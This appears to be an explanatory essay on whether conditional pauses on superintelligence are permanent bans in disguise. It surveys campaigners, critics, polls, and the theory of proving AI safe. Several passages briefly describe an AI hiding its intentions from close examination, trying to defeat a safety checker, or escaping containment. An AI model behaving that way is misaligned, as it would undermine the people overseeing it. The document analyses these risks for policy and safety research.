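# Are Conditional AI Pauses Permanent Bans in Disguise?

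## The demands and the charge against them

Since 2023, several organisations have campaigned for a halt to developing the most powerful artificial intelligence. Most want the halt to last only until scientists know how to build such systems safely. The usual target is superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies have named superintelligence as their goal.

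Critics charge that a conditional ban on AI is a permanent one, in intention or in effect, despite the word "until". They argue that nobody will ever meet the condition, or that no government will ever admit that somebody has met it, so a ban presented as temporary will stay. Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose most restrictions, make this charge. So do some sympathetic critics, who take the dangers of AI seriously but object to the form of the ban that campaigners demand.

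### Bans with a date, a condition, or neither

A time-limited ban ends on a fixed day. Legislatures usually do this with a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on that day unless they renew it. A conditional ban (also called a "conditional pause" or "conditional moratorium") ends when a stated condition, its exit condition, is met, whatever the date. A permanent ban has no end date or exit condition, so it lasts unless a new political decision, such as a repeal, ends it.

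The best-known demand with a date came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. On 22 March 2023, its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people signed, but the laboratories continued training.

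The six-month timeline was less definite than people tend to remember. "At least" made six months a minimum, and elsewhere in the letter the Future of Life Institute wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once there was well-justified confidence that their effects would be good and their risks manageable. That condition for ending the pause had no deadline. Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute stressed that it was not asking for a stop to all AI research. It also conceded that the wider governance work it had listed, such as new regulators and an auditing system, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

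In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute dropped the date altogether. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 70,000 people have signed, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Under the statement, governments should lift the ban only when there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. The public must also strongly support the decision, so either division among scientists or public opposition would be enough to keep it in place. The institute did not specify who would declare a consensus or how public buy-in would be measured.

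The target of the ban also changed. In 2023 the institute wanted to stop the next round of training runs, whereas the Statement concerns a kind of system that nobody had yet built. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained that he signed because he read the Statement narrowly, as a demand that nobody take a step with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence under present conditions. He added that the loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own forecasts the ban would hardly affect the industry during that time.

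Some signatories dislike the word "ban". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Campaigners compare it to the regulation of medicine. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the US drug regulator's regime as a strict ban on medicines that have not yet passed clinical trials and independent review. The burden of proof lies with the manufacturer, which must make its case and loses if it cannot. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to present something like a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably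 safe for a stated use. Few people call drug approval a permanent ban, because manufacturers win approvals every year, but people disagree about whether an AI developer could ever win one.

Permanent bans have also been proposed, sometimes alongside conditional ones. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a regulator has set safety rules.

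### Who is campaigning

Besides FLI, PauseAI and ControlAI come up repeatedly in this dispute. PauseAI, a grassroots group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and lobbies for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. ControlAI, a London non-profit, lobbies legislators directly. Its head, Andrea Miotti, called for a prohibition in a 2026 Time op-ed, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

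The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the oldest of the three. It worked for two decades on alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and then concluded that nobody was likely to solve it in time. In *The Problem*, MIRI says that nobody should build superintelligence, "at minimum" until scientists agree that humanity would survive it. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued for a worldwide ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) observes that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

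Proposed delays have grown longer since the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that bringing the risk very low would take "many years of slowdown". In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes a family of plans for a global pause "hopefully lasting decades". People would use the time to research alignment or enhance human intelligence, or would "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. For a 60-year-old, a conditional ban lasting forty years is much the same as a permanent one, which is part of why some people find the charge persuasive.

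### Three versions of the charge

Critics often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

The motive version of the charge is that campaigners want AI stopped for good and add an exit condition to make the demand sound moderate. Evidence for or against it would have to come from what campaigners have written and said, particularly to one another. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, came close to this version when, as Mowshowitz reports, he called the 2025 Statement a "Stop AI" letter. A reader commenting under Mowshowitz's post said more bluntly that the two conditions looked like "an excuse to just stomp on" AI in general, "more or less forever".

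The suspicion has some basis. In a discussion of *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one participant pointed out that signing a common text means allying with people who endorse a permanent ban, "who do exist". The participant also found it inconvenient to fit a phrase such as "until it's actually safe to proceed" into a one-sentence statement.

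Longer texts against the bans tend not to discuss motive or the exit condition. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) is an accelerationist essay that regards creating superintelligent "mind children" as a cosmic duty. It quotes both of the Statement's conditions in full but does not discuss them, because it holds that this philosophy makes it "mandatory for us to strongly oppose" any ban on the research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded similarly to the Sanders bill. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), its president, Daniel Castro, attacked a "sweeping ban on future advances" without mentioning that one half of the bill was a temporary pause. Both texts treat a ban with an exit condition as a ban, without accusing anybody of hiding an aim.

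The standard version of the charge grants that campaigners mean what they say but holds that no AI system could pass their test. The relevant evidence is technical and concerns what researchers can establish about a system before its release. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) is the fullest early statement of this version by a sympathetic critic. Barnett argued that safety researchers worry most about an AI that hides its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Good behaviour under examination would prove little about such an AI. Without an "incredible breakthrough" in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), he did not expect any company to prove its system safe within six months. He doubted that one could do it in decades, "or perhaps even centuries".

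How far this applies depends on what "prove" means. Mowshowitz agrees that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He still supports the Statement because he thinks the real test is whether developers have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things. The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the "until proven safe" element more than he would have objected to a plain "never". The reader who suspected an excuse also doubted the requirement for public support, asking whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to the mobile phone, had ever met such criteria, given the moral panics that greeted so many of them.

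The politics version of the charge is that a pause, once begun, will continue whatever its supporters intended. This could be true even if they are sincere and the test for ending the pause can be met, so the evidence would have to come from earlier moratoria and the way institutions behave. Barnett also makes this argument, citing cases such as Germany's moratorium on nuclear power. He suggests that other groups could take over a pause, including people who fear for their jobs and people who prefer the status quo. A pause could also be prolonged by a compute overhang, the computing power that accumulates during a pause and could allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. A longer pause would mean a bigger jump, which gives a government that expects it a reason to extend the pause. In 2023 Barnett put the chance at between 10% and 50% that society would impose legal restrictions with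 no fixed expiry date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years.

Bostrom is an unexpected ally for him, since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he had already told an interviewer that humanity might be too cautious and never build human-level AI, an outcome he thought unlikely but tragic. His 2026 paper lists ways a pause could go wrong, including a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". This could happen through ordinary procrastination, as when a swimmer who means to get into cold water keeps putting it off. It could also happen without any weakness of will. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting suits them, and by the time they are old, a new group with the same interest has replaced them.

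Bostrom thinks competition between countries and companies would probably break such a habit. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. Treaty advocates want to create something close to such a body.

In another version of the argument, no official has to extend the pause. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, attributes the speed of AI progress to a surge of investment on top of the slow, steady fall in the price of computing. Wolajacy argues that investors frighten easily and would withdraw their money if the work stopped even once, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, even if the law expires on schedule.

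One common objection conflicts with the charge of permanence, because it holds that a pause would not work. Lifland quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". ITIF and Mindplex both predict that China would continue anyway. If they are right, a country that imposed a national ban would lose its lead without keeping superintelligence out of the world, and "permanent" would be the wrong complaint about the ban.

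### Why "never" troubles the critics

A permanent ban would forfeit the benefits of advanced AI, whereas a delay would only postpone them. Critics expect these benefits to be very large. ITIF mentions medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families, and Barnett mentions cures for ageing and a many-fold rise in wealth. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people already die every day, and writes that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence.

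He turns this into a small calculation. Suppose that people now alive have on average 40 years left. Suppose also that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it immediately beats never building it, in expected years of life, whenever

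(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result leans heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the same formula would put the limit at one in three. Bostrom also counts only people who already exist and sets aside the future generations whom extinction would prevent, a choice that favours haste.

The result changes once Bostrom allows a third option, which is to wait and then build. Safety research lowers *x* during the wait, but people keep dying of ordinary causes. For most of the settings he tries, the best delay is under ten years, and sometimes zero. A long delay is best only if the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly, and never building is best only if the risk is extreme and hardly falls. Someone who accepts his assumptions can therefore welcome a three-year pause and regard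 an endless one as a catastrophe, which is why such critics care so much about whether the exit condition is real.

They also expect an endless ban to need harsher enforcement than a short one. Barnett estimated in 2023 that the computation needed to train a human-level system might eventually cost only about $1 million, and the price of computing was halving every two or three years. Even if a treaty raised hardware costs tenfold, it might add no more than a decade of delay. After that the authorities would have to watch a great many people, and he thought it plausible that only a "global police state" could enforce the ban for more than a few decades. The same objection came up at a New York conference in November 2026, when Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exemptions for narrow models. Max Hodak, a co-founder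 of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing one would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that a society that stopped AI development is unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. She compares someone who fears a permanent stop to a man on fire who refuses water in case he can never get warm again. She writes that forever is a long time and that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

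## Whether campaigners secretly want a permanent ban

Testing the charge that campaigners secretly want a permanent ban means looking at what they say they want in the end. These statements are weak evidence by themselves, because someone who wanted AI stopped for good but feared the public would object would also promise that the ban was temporary. A statement deserves more weight if the speaker loses allies by making it or concedes something critics can use.

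### MIRI's final aim

MIRI's language sounds the most final. MIRI (2024) titled the objective of its communications strategy "Shut it Down" and said that it wanted the major powers to end the development of frontier AI (the most capable general models) worldwide. But in a footnote to that title, MIRI wrote that never building systems smarter than humans "would be tragic" because so much potential would be wasted. It wants humanity to build them, but only after learning how to do so safely. MIRI's Rob Bensinger put this more strongly on Twitter, writing that the organisation's leadership would regard never building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most mental work) as the worst catastrophe in history, because nearly all of the future's value would be lost.

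Yudkowsky and Soares say the same in the online supplement to their book. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recalls spending several years as an accelerationist. He and Soares write that they would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds", and they reject the choice between "now" and "never" as a false one. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* answers no, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or some rogue actor would get round the ban. They also guess that keeping humanity at its present level of competence forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", which is close to Barnett's objection to an endless ban, and they would think it a poor choice even without the coercion.

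Yudkowsky and Soares propose using the time gained by a pause to make people smarter. They hope that over several decades, biotechnology could produce researchers so capable that they would expect an engineering project to finish on time and under budget only if it really was going to. Such researchers might get superintelligence right on the first attempt, which Yudkowsky and Soares think today's scientific community cannot do because it relies too much on trial and error.

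Advocates of a ban risk losing support when they endorse genetic enhancement and hope for descendants who explore the stars. Many people who might support a ban dislike the idea of engineered humans at least as much as the idea of thinking machines, so a group that only wanted their signatures would keep quiet about both subjects. Yudkowsky also held these hopes before he turned against building AI quickly. If he secretly wanted a permanent ban, he would have to have given them up in private while still professing them to audiences that often find them off-putting.

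The evidence on MIRI is mixed, however. Its wish to build superintelligence someday appears in a footnote, while "Shut it Down" is the title. The treaty it proposes to governments has a similar imbalance. The first article of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, prohibits countries from developing superintelligence "by any means". The preamble refers to preventing it "under present conditions", which implies that the ban could end but doesn't say how. The articles would bind governments that signed the treaty, whatever its drafters had written elsewhere about their long-term hopes.

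MIRI's communications strategy also contains the best evidence that some people in this movement are hiding their real views. It says that many people at more pragmatic organisations agree with MIRI in private but offer "the watered-down version" in public. MIRI has an interest in believing that it has silent supporters, but if it is right, some public proposals understate how strict a halt their authors want. This would not show that they want a permanent halt, because MIRI, whose view they are said to share, wants superintelligence built eventually.

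It is less clear how long "eventually" might be. In a briefing on extinction risk, MIRI (2024) wrote that a safe way forward would likely require superintelligence "to be delayed for a long time". In *The Problem*, MIRI says it expects that AI can in principle be built without the present defects, but calls this a long-term hope. MIRI researchers have since written that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so governments should prepare for a long one. A reader on LessWrong objected that the researchers had blurred the claim that a halt must last for decades with the claim that it might have to, and agreed only with the second.

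### PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute

PauseAI's *FAQ* denies that the group wants to ban all AI and says that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists. It says that almost all existing systems and most future ones would stay legal, and that the ban on more powerful general systems would last until people know how to build "provably safe AI" and have it under democratic control. PauseAI would have reason to give this answer whatever it wanted, since any campaign would want to reassure a newcomer who asks whether its members are just scared of technology.

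In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), Matilda da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and say that they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. They chose the pause partly because a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand" and cannot rally behind a hedged set of policies. Their full view is more flexible than the slogan, and they openly acknowledge the difference.

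Da Rui and Fournes also turn some potential allies away. They list being taken for Luddites among the ways their movement could fail, and their remedy includes "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment". They are wary of what they see as an inflammatory and occasionally violent strand in the wider anti-AI scene. Turning those people away leaves PauseAI with fewer supporters, when it badly wants more. But da Rui and Fournes were asking the AI safety community for money, and many potential donors there like technology, so the disavowal probably helped them with that audience.

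Critics can more easily quote Holly Elmore, who spoke for PauseAI before founding the separate organisation PauseAI US. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she defined a pause as "an indefinite global pause" on AI more advanced than what already existed. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she said that researchers might discover that superintelligence can never be made safe in advance, in which case "we might end up putting our effort into never developing" it. She suggested taking "maybe even a century" to find out. When people asked her how she would end the pause, she said that nobody yet knew and that campaigners did not owe companies criteria for restarting. She argued that the companies owed the public a reasonable guarantee of safety.

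Elmore plainly accepts "never" as a possible result, but that doesn't mean she is seeking it. In the same interview, she described a way for the pause to end even without a guarantee. She would feel much better about going ahead if humanity had exhausted the means of making AI safe and then voted to take the risk, in a truly representative worldwide discussion. She also said that safe AI would have many benefits, though only that people "maybe should try to get" them. Someone trying to disguise a permanent ban would be unlikely to volunteer that it might last a century or forever, so her candour counts against a hidden motive. But it also gives critics good reason to keep fearing a very long ban.

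Andrea Miotti of ControlAI states the demand more bluntly. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) and his op-ed for Time both call for a prohibition, and neither headline includes a condition for lifting it. ControlAI summarizes the treaty article as saying that countries need to ban superintelligent AI to stay in control. That reason would lapse if people learned to control a superintelligence, so it fits a conditional ban. Somebody who read only the headlines could still fairly think he wanted a permanent one, though editors often write headlines.

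The Future of Life Institute put its two exit conditions in the sentence that every signatory of the 2025 Statement endorsed, but they are easily left out of summaries. In Hardin's press release for the institute, its president, Max Tegmark, shortened the demand to "experts want to ban it".

### From six months to no date

Critics can point out that the campaign asked for a six-month pause in 2023 but by 2025 had stopped specifying a length. If the same organisation keeps pushing back its deadline, outsiders may reasonably suspect that it never meant to keep to one.

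However, much of the apparent change comes from comparing different groups, since some campaigners held the open-ended position from the start. Yudkowsky was already demanding an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs in 2023. PauseAI's demand was also indefinite, and Elmore complained that people often confused it with the six-month letter. The Future of Life Institute did move from a short-term demand to an open-ended one, but it narrowed its target at the same time, from the next generation of models to superintelligence.

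Sincere campaigners could also have lengthened their demands. The laboratories ignored the call for a six-month pause, so nobody wrote the safety protocols it was meant to allow time for, while the systems became much more capable. A campaigner who thought in 2023 that six months might be a useful start could easily think by 2025 that a longer pause was needed. Since someone who had always wanted a permanent ban would have behaved in much the same way, the sequence of demands is weak evidence for either explanation.

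Support for a very long pause does not show that someone wants a permanent ban either. Barnett noted that the philosopher William MacAskill had suggested that humanity might spend "a million years" reflecting before taking irreversible technological steps. He also cited an old calculation of Bostrom's, in which a delay of more than ten million years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. People who reason like this care about the enormous number of lives that the future could hold. They can accept a long delay because it would sacrifice little of what they value, but a permanent ban could sacrifice most of it. Although nobody now alive would see the difference, their aim is therefore far from a permanent ban.

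David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in a 2023 exchange with Barnett, wanted continued restrictions on any types of system "that aren't pretty rigorously provably safe, forever". He also said that his end goal was for developers to build only safe systems, including ones that were in effect superhuman, as soon as anybody could. He was describing a permanent rule that safe systems could satisfy, much like drug law, which also has no end date. Barnett replied that he was fine with locking in rules that would stop dangerous AI, if people knew how to write them. He objected to calling this a moratorium, which in ordinary use means that nobody builds the technology at all until the moratorium ends. Whether Manheim's rule would amount to a permanent ban depends on how strict the "rigorously provably safe" standard is.

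### Allies with other reasons

Even if every organiser is sincere, the people who sign their statements may want something else. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists some signatories of the 2025 Statement. Besides the three in its headline, they include the former national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was an early supporter of Donald Trump. Such a group is unlikely to share a single motive, and some of them probably agree on little beyond the one sentence they signed.

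At least one signatory, the actor Stephen Fry, gave a reason that is hard to reconcile with the sentence he signed. He said in Hardin's press release that superintelligence "by definition" would be a power that people "could neither understand nor control", and called it "a frontier too far". If that is true by definition, no research could satisfy the Statement's condition that superintelligence be controllable. Fry also said that people don't need superintelligence to get the most from AI. Some campaigners similarly argue that less powerful systems can provide nearly all the benefits humanity really wants. Anyone who believes this has little reason to press for an end to the ban, even after a breakthrough in safety.

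Public opinion is just as mixed. In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed. Transformer reported that a further 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. The U.S. institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), combined the two groups into a 64% share who want it either never built or not built until it is proven safe. Hardin's press release then described the same 64% as wanting no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. That wording attributes a conditional view to the whole group, although nearly half had chosen "never".

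This is careless at best, and it illustrates why a campaign might prefer a text that both groups can support. It is weaker evidence of what the institute itself wants, because the institute also published the separate figures.

Many of the reasons people give for opposing superhuman AI would also remain if it were proved safe. When Bryson Gillette asked which risks were good reasons not to develop it, two-thirds chose human extinction and the same share chose loss of control. A proof of safety would address both. But 65% chose the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology, and 61% chose the transformation of human society and values. A perfectly controllable superintelligence might make both of these worse. A proof of safety would not address worries about jobs either. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities,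 up from 56% a year earlier. Most people in that poll also wanted a human involved in reading medical scans even if the AI tool were proved more accurate, so proof does not always satisfy the public.

Dislike of technology doesn't explain all of this. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79% of the people who knew most about what current AI can do thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48% of those who knew least. Most Americans don't seem to reject AI on principle either. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, 49.5% disagreed.

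Allies who support a pause for other reasons matter most when someone claims to have met the exit condition. Supporters who feared only extinction could then drop their opposition. Those who feared for their jobs or their faith would have no reason to, and the 2025 Statement's demand for public buy-in would give them a formal say. Da Rui and Fournes plan for the danger that other causes will capture their movement by letting the central organisation revoke a local chapter's right to use the PauseAI name, but the organisation has no such power over voters or legislators.

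A ban could also come about for reasons unrelated to safety. Elmore discussed a law that would make training data so expensive that nobody could afford to build large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. She would not promote such a law, because it would obscure the danger that worries her, but she said she would be interested in any policy with enough support that led to a pause. Such a law would have no reason to include a safety test, and passing one would not lift it.

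### Those who say "never" openly

Some people openly demand a permanent ban. Sanders's bill would impose one on superintelligence, and Stop AI, a protest group from the San Francisco Bay Area, has called for one on artificial general intelligence. Many members of the public are also willing to voice this view, with 30% of American adults choosing "never" in the Future of Life Institute's own poll.

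Their openness weakens the charge that other campaigners secretly want a permanent ban, since a group that wanted one could join them. But a group could still have reason to hide that aim, because an exit condition attracts the 34% who want AI once it is safe, as well as scientists who would never sign a text that rejected the technology outright. A campaigner who included the condition only to win support, however, would have little reason to write, as MIRI does, that a world without superintelligence would be a tragedy. The charge therefore looks false for MIRI's leaders, at least. It is certainly true of some of the thousands of people who signed the Statement, but nobody can say how many.

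Even if we knew campaigners' motives, we still wouldn't know what a ban would do. Barnett notes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that, besides extending a temporary pause, governments could write rules so strict that they worked like a ban. His example is American nuclear power, where building a new plant is technically legal but capacity has been almost flat since 1990. A ban could also end even if a campaigner who helped to pass it secretly wanted it to be permanent. If the law set an attainable test and had an independent judge, the ban would end when a developer passed the test.

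## Whether any AI system could be proven safe

Whether a developer could ever pass the test depends on what "proven safe" means, and campaigners don't all ask for the same thing. It could mean a mathematical proof that a system will never do certain things, a measured risk below a set number (roughly what regulators ask of nuclear reactors), or a reasoned case good enough to satisfy experts. Barnett doubted that any company would manage a proof "in a strict sense" for decades, and the charge that a conditional pause is a permanent ban in disguise is strongest if proof is meant that way.

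### What computability theory rules out

According to one argument, nobody can prove an advanced AI safe, even in principle. The argument starts from Alan Turing's proof, published in the 1930s, that no procedure can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to itself, then runs forever if the procedure predicts that it will stop and stops if the procedure predicts that it will run forever. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so no procedure can be right about every program.

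*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a result about harm. It describes a program, HaltHarm, that runs another program in isolation and then harms people. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if and only if the other program stops. Anyone with a checker that could always tell whether a program will harm people could use it on HaltHarm to learn whether the other program stops. Turing showed that nobody can do this for every program, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

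Rice's theorem (1953) shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not apply to facts about a program's text. As *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes, a checker can easily tell whether a program's description has at most 100 states, but safety is about what a system does.

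To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They concluded that total containment is impossible, and that a checker could at best have a very small error rate, but never zero. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is at least as pessimistic. In 2012 he argued that nobody should let an AI out of confinement under any circumstances, and in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he argues that even if somebody built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible.

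If lifting a ban required a checker that worked on every possible program, the ban would be permanent regardless of further research. But a developer would submit one particular program. For this reason, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, accepts the proof that no such checker can exist but rejects the conclusion that a superintelligence cannot be contained. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs, since its makers could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people have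 reasons for choosing which ones they carry out.

CSER is right about the theorem, but this does not show that anybody can build a superintelligence simple enough to check, and CSER did not claim that anybody could. When the journalist Pearson (2016) covered an early version of the paper, he suggested that makers might get an AI to behave properly from the start. Alfonseca doubted that this would ever be feasible for a superintelligence. He may be right, but his doubt is a judgement about engineering that his theorem does not support.

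Newer theorems have the same gap between what holds for all programs and what holds for one. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper who reads a program written by an AI and must decide whether to run it. The rule is that the program must never open a certain safe. The gatekeeper can confirm that a program breaks the rule by running it until the safe opens, but watching a program that keeps running can't confirm that the safe will stay shut. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. That program obeys the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since the eighteenth century.

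Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state a machine might reach. But a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, and 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some limits also hold however much computing power the checker has. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives one from the amount of information in a system. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some systems would be safe even though nobody could prove it within a given formal framework.

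It hardly matters for a conditional ban that some safe systems cannot be proven safe, because a regulator does not have to recognise every safe system. It only needs a test that every unsafe system fails and at least one safe and useful system passes. For example, the core of the Linux operating system accepts small extension programs only if a checker, the eBPF verifier, can prove them safe. The verifier also rejects some harmless programs, but this does not amount to a ban on extensions, because programmers can write in a style that it accepts.

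Such cautious tests may reject a larger share of safe systems as complexity rises. Pérez-Acle tried a crude checker on every possible toy model with three, four or five states, approving only those that contained no forbidden action. It never approved an unsafe model, but it approved only 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. If something similar happened with real systems, a test could avoid approving any unsafe system and still reject nearly everything worth building. Pérez-Acle warns, however, against reading these figures as a consequence of the theorems.

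Ordinary programs are much easier to check than the theorems might suggest. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and about 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe. Running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. The hard cases are programs written to defeat the checker. This is only partly reassuring, because safety researchers worry most about an AI that would try to defeat it.

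In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they argue that developers could build an AI from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and that the whole system would then be provably aligned too. On this view, safety has to come from a system's design, because nobody can reliably add or confirm it afterwards.

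### Building a system that carries its own proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Omohundro propose using AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as proof-carrying code, which is software with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification. Powerful chips would run only code with such a proof. They compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically.

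An AI that nobody trusts could write the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. No AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement, so a person could rely on the result without understanding the system or the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about neural networks, which underlie today's leading AI models, because their inner workings are too messy. They would instead extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described doing this with a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted the network's method into Python code, and his group then proved that the code added any numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen in training. He called it a toy example,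 and language models are far larger and more complex than a network that adds.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, doubts the method will scale. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says even a small model with a few billion parameters is "wildly larger" than anything verification tools can usefully handle. He also thinks explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, developers might be able to pass the test with a provably safe system only by making it weaker. The ban would then end for that system but continue for superintelligence, the technology that critics of a permanent ban fear losing.

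Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods that does not require anyone to understand the network. Tegmark and Stuart Russell are among the co-authors. The method has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions would affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
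- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

The certificate can show that the probability of failure is below some limit, rather than that failure is impossible, so this approach is as much about measured risk as about strict proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no guarantee, to level 10, a complete proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and they think strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

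A certificate is only as reliable as the world model behind it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a million per step, even a flawless proof would guarantee only about a 37% chance that a plan of a million steps is safe, though the actual chance might be much higher.

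### Writing down what counts as harm

A proof also needs an exact statement of what it is supposed to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro mention the specification "don't drive humanity extinct" but set it aside as complex and recommend starting with easier ones. The requirement that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials is simple to state formally, but a specification for a general assistant is much harder to write.

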